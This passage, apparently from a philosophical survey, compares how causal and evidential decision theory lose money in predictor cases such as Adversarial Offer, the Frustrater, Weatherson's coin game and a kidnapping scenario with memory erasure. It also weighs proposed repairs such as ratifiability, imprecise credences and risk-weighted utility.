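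Some philosophers discount a sure loss as evidence against a decision rule if the bookmaker knows more than the bettor. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this objection by having a separate predictor fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed, so the seller knows no more about the contents than the buyer.

Causalists can also point out that CDT's advice changes over time in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, people should pay to commit themselves to one box before the predictor examines them, but take both boxes afterwards. EDT's advice changes too when the chooser can see into both boxes. In those cases, though, the advice changes because the chooser loses influence over the contents or learns what they are. Nothing relevant happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday, so it is hard to see what could justify paying on Monday to prevent a choice that he will think reasonable on Tuesday.

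### Ways to avoid the purchase

A causalist could deny that anyone can predict the buyer. Neal classes Adversarial Offer, like Newcomb Insurance, as an unstable problem, where a wavering chooser's final act is in effect random. If so, a seller who only sorted people into groups could predict such a buyer no better than chance, and the buyer would gain at least $0.50 on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument requires only a slight pattern in people's choices. They cite a computer program that has played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61 percent more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

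Tossing a coin to choose a box would protect a buyer if the seller could not foresee the result. But as in Ahmed's Dicing with Death, CDT never ranks tossing the coin strictly above each of the two boxes, and a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically complies with CDT and remains predictable. The seller can also discourage coin tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin.

Requiring a ratifiable act doesn't help, because Adversarial Offer has none. A buyer who is sure of taking one box will prefer the other, and a buyer who is sure of declining will think both boxes are probably full and prefer to buy one. If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, choosing between the boxes at random is ratifiable and makes a profit. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, a buyer who is sure of randomising will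 prefer to buy nothing, and again no option is ratifiable.

Versions of CDT that let the buyer lean partly toward each of several options have an equilibrium, in which the buyer is evenly divided between the boxes. But the buyer still ends up with one of the boxes, so the loss remains if the seller can predict which one. Best-equilibrium CDT doesn't prevent the loss either, because declining is not an equilibrium.

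Another repair makes the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan that CDT would have favoured on Monday. Buying nothing is a better plan than paying $0.20, so the buyer avoids the certain loss, but buying a box still looks better than both. The repair also has the odd consequence that an unrelated earlier decision can change what someone should do. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans them on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday CDT would favour a plan to take one box, so under the repair they should take one box on Saturday. If they had not had the peppermint decision to make, there would have been no earlier plan to follow, and they should take both boxes.

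The most promising repair gives up precise credences. A buyer might hold several probability distributions at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If they judge each act by its lowest expected value across these distributions, declining looks better than either purchase. This rule still recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every distribution. Borchert defends greater use of imprecise credences in decision theory and thinks the same considerations apply to Adversarial Offer. The drawback is that the rule can reject both of two bets even though at least one of them must be favourable.

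### Refusing a safe $40

Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* introduced the Frustrater, a problem in which the chooser may take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, and their contents depend on a reliable prediction.

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

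The causal values of A and B always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. If the predictor's accuracy r is 0.9 and its errors fall equally on the other two options, people who take a box average $7.50. EDT recommends the envelope whenever r is above about 0.47, compared with 0.33 for random guessing among the three options.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, which makes their criticism of CDT unusual. They think that taking the envelope is rational in the Frustrater, and that the usual dominance argument for two-boxing rests on a false principle. They propose instead that a rule should rely only on a quantity to which the chooser has stable access, meaning that the chooser can know of some act that it maximises the quantity, and can still know this on the supposition that they choose that act. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer knows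 throughout that two-boxing yields more than one-boxing would. In the Frustrater, whichever box seems to have the highest causal value no longer seems to once the chooser settles on it. It may be hard to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope, and Borchert and Spencer build a hybrid of the two problems in *Newcomb, Frustrated* to show the difficulty.

Solomon thinks that the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person might square that probability. Suppose the chooser gives credence 0.5 to a forecast of the envelope and 0.25 to each box. Box A then yields at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its risk-weighted value is

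0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

The envelope is still worth $40. At r = 0.9, a risk-averse follower of CDT who deliberates to equilibrium leans about 85 percent towards the envelope. Causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can instead say that the intuition in favour of the envelope is mistaken.

Risk aversion doesn't make the envelope ratifiable, because a chooser who was certain of taking it would expect about $50 in each box, and the risk-weighted value of a box would rise to $45.25. Solomon's answer also doesn't carry over well to Adversarial Offer. If probabilities are squared in the same way and errors again fall equally on the other options, the buyer's inclination to decline would settle at only about 5 percent.

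In Spencer's two-stage version of the Frustrater, the chooser can enter one room and collect $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. A risk-neutral follower of CDT expects that she would take a box in the second room and do badly, so she settles for $35, although she could have had $40 for certain there. A related case, *Frustration and Delay*, offers box A now, box B now, or a free $1,000 together with a choice between the boxes five minutes later. Followers of CDT decline the $1,000 and gain nothing in return.

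### Evidentialists who end up poorer

Weatherson's example turns the comparison of winnings against EDT. Someone sees how a fair coin has landed and then publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon who has not seen the coin tries to guess how it landed. The chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin | Act | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
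| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the game, the demon predicts with near-perfect accuracy what the chooser will do after heads and after tails. It then bases its guess on this prediction and the act it sees. If it expected the same act either way, or if the act surprises it, it guesses at random.

After heads, Up is better whatever the demon guesses, and the demon knows this. The two rules can differ only after tails:

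- If the demon expected Up after tails, it guesses at random. Up is worth 34 and Down 22.
- If the demon expected Down after tails, it takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails. Up is worth 40 and Down 44.

EDT recommends Down because, when the demon has predicted correctly, Down pays 44 and Up pays 34. The choices of people who follow EDT therefore reveal how the coin landed. They get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's causal theory favours Up, because Up pays 12 more than Down if the demon expected Up, while Down pays only 4 more than Up if the demon expected Down. People who follow this theory always choose Up, so the demon learns nothing about the coin, and they average 127.

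Not every version of CDT does better than EDT here. Both acts are ratifiable after tails, and Arntzenius's best-equilibrium version recommends the same act as EDT. The result also depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the demon guessed in the same way but less accurately, EDT would recommend Down after tails only when r was above about 0.64.

Evidentialists can reply that someone who has seen tails has no chance of winning the 400. Among such people, those who choose Down get 44 and those who choose Up average 34. Weatherson would accept this as a defence of Down, since he is criticising the argument from winnings, not EDT itself. He shows how arbitrary that argument can be by replacing the 400 with some other positive number x. Gallow's followers then average (108 + x)/4, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. But x is irrelevant to the choice after tails, which is where the theories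 disagree.

An evidentialist could still rescue the argument by comparing only people who choose with the same information. That would favour Down after tails and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But the same kind of comparison causes trouble in a case without a predictor.

### Paying for better news

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case in which kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is green with probability 0.9 after heads and red with probability 0.9 after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red.

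Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light makes torture 90 percent likely. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round and seeing a light he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails. The probability of torture is then 86.7 percent, so under EDT he should pay. Over many such games, followers of EDT would pay an average of $1.09 each, and their captors would torture half of them, the same share as for people who never pay.

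Comparing people with the same information is misleading here. When payers see red, torture follows 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for people who don't pay. The payers' percentage is lower only because they cause themselves to see red more often.

Isaacs and Levinstein distinguish John's payment from paying not to see into Newcomb's opaque box. EDT also recommends paying not to look, because anyone who saw the contents would take both boxes. According to Wells, an evidentialist facing a 90 percent accurate predictor would pay up to $799,000 for this. But evidentialists who pay a small fee still end up richer than causalists, and the fee keeps them from making a later choice that they now hope to avoid. John's payment doesn't do this, because he has no later choice to make.

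Evidentialists have several possible replies:

- **Self-locating belief.** Some philosophers hold that seeing red should tell John only that at least one of his lights is red. The probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, and EDT tells him to keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein block this reply by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that he never has the same experience twice.
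- **The tickle defence.** John might try to find out from his own inclinations whether he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that the strength of the evidence depends on what he actually does, so knowing his inclinations would not remove the correlation.
- **Ratifiability.** Requiring a ratifiable act would plausibly change EDT's advice. Isaacs and Levinstein distrust the requirement because some problems have no ratifiable act, and adopting it would in any case mean giving up EDT in its classic form.

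In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) also uses memory loss to extract money from followers of EDT, and here the loss is certain. The bookmaker needs to know only what Beauty knows when she wakes, which is the colour of her room. She accepts the bets even if she fully understands what he is doing.

How foolish these losses look may depend on the details of the story. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) describes two professors, one for each rule, who look equally foolish. The causalist keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets, because each outlet has already predicted what he will do and touching it is better whatever it predicted. He gets a shock every time, while people who leave the outlets alone never do. The evidentialist wants to give a visitor one shock with a stun gun, because if a machine predicted that she would refrain,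 it gave the visitor 20 shocks last week. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, she covers her ears. Elga considers these the same problem with different details, and concludes that people's intuitions about at least one of them must be wrong.

### What the losses depend on

The table gives average results for people who follow the losing rule and for people who make a better choice. The figures for the Frustrater assume r = 0.9, with errors split equally among the other options.

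| Case | Losing rule | Average result | Better choice | Accuracy at which the loss begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | CDT | −$0.25 | $0 | 0.67 |
| The same, with Monday's offer | CDT | −$0.20 | $0 | 0.73 |
| Frustrater | CDT | $7.50 | $40 | 0.47 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | EDT | −$1,000 | $1,000 | 0.97 |
| Weatherson's coin game | EDT | 42 | 127 | 0.64 |
| John's red light | EDT | −$1.09 | $0 | No predictor |

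The predictor's accuracy alone is enough to cause CDT's losses in Adversarial Offer and the Frustrater, where the chooser acts only once. The $0.20 that CDT recommends paying on Monday also depends on the order of the choices. If the buyer could fix a whole plan on Monday, CDT would no longer recommend paying to cancel, but would still recommend a plan to buy a box.

EDT loses in all three cases because the chooser decides after learning something, or pays not to learn it. If Eva, Weatherson's chooser and John could each commit to a whole plan at the start, EDT would recommend the better choice in every case, even if the predictor had already made its forecast.

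A rule that judges policies before the predictor acts, and before the chooser learns anything, avoids every loss in the table. But when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, it recommends taking one box and leaving $1,000 in plain view. EDT and CDT both reject that choice, although Greene points out that their followers tend to end up poor in that problem. No rule can earn the most in every problem because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, a problem could pay people for using some other rule. They consider such a shortfall less damaging than a voluntary loss, because the chooser had no option that would have avoided it. But someone who rejects CDT because its followers lose money they could have kept has the same reason to reject EDT.
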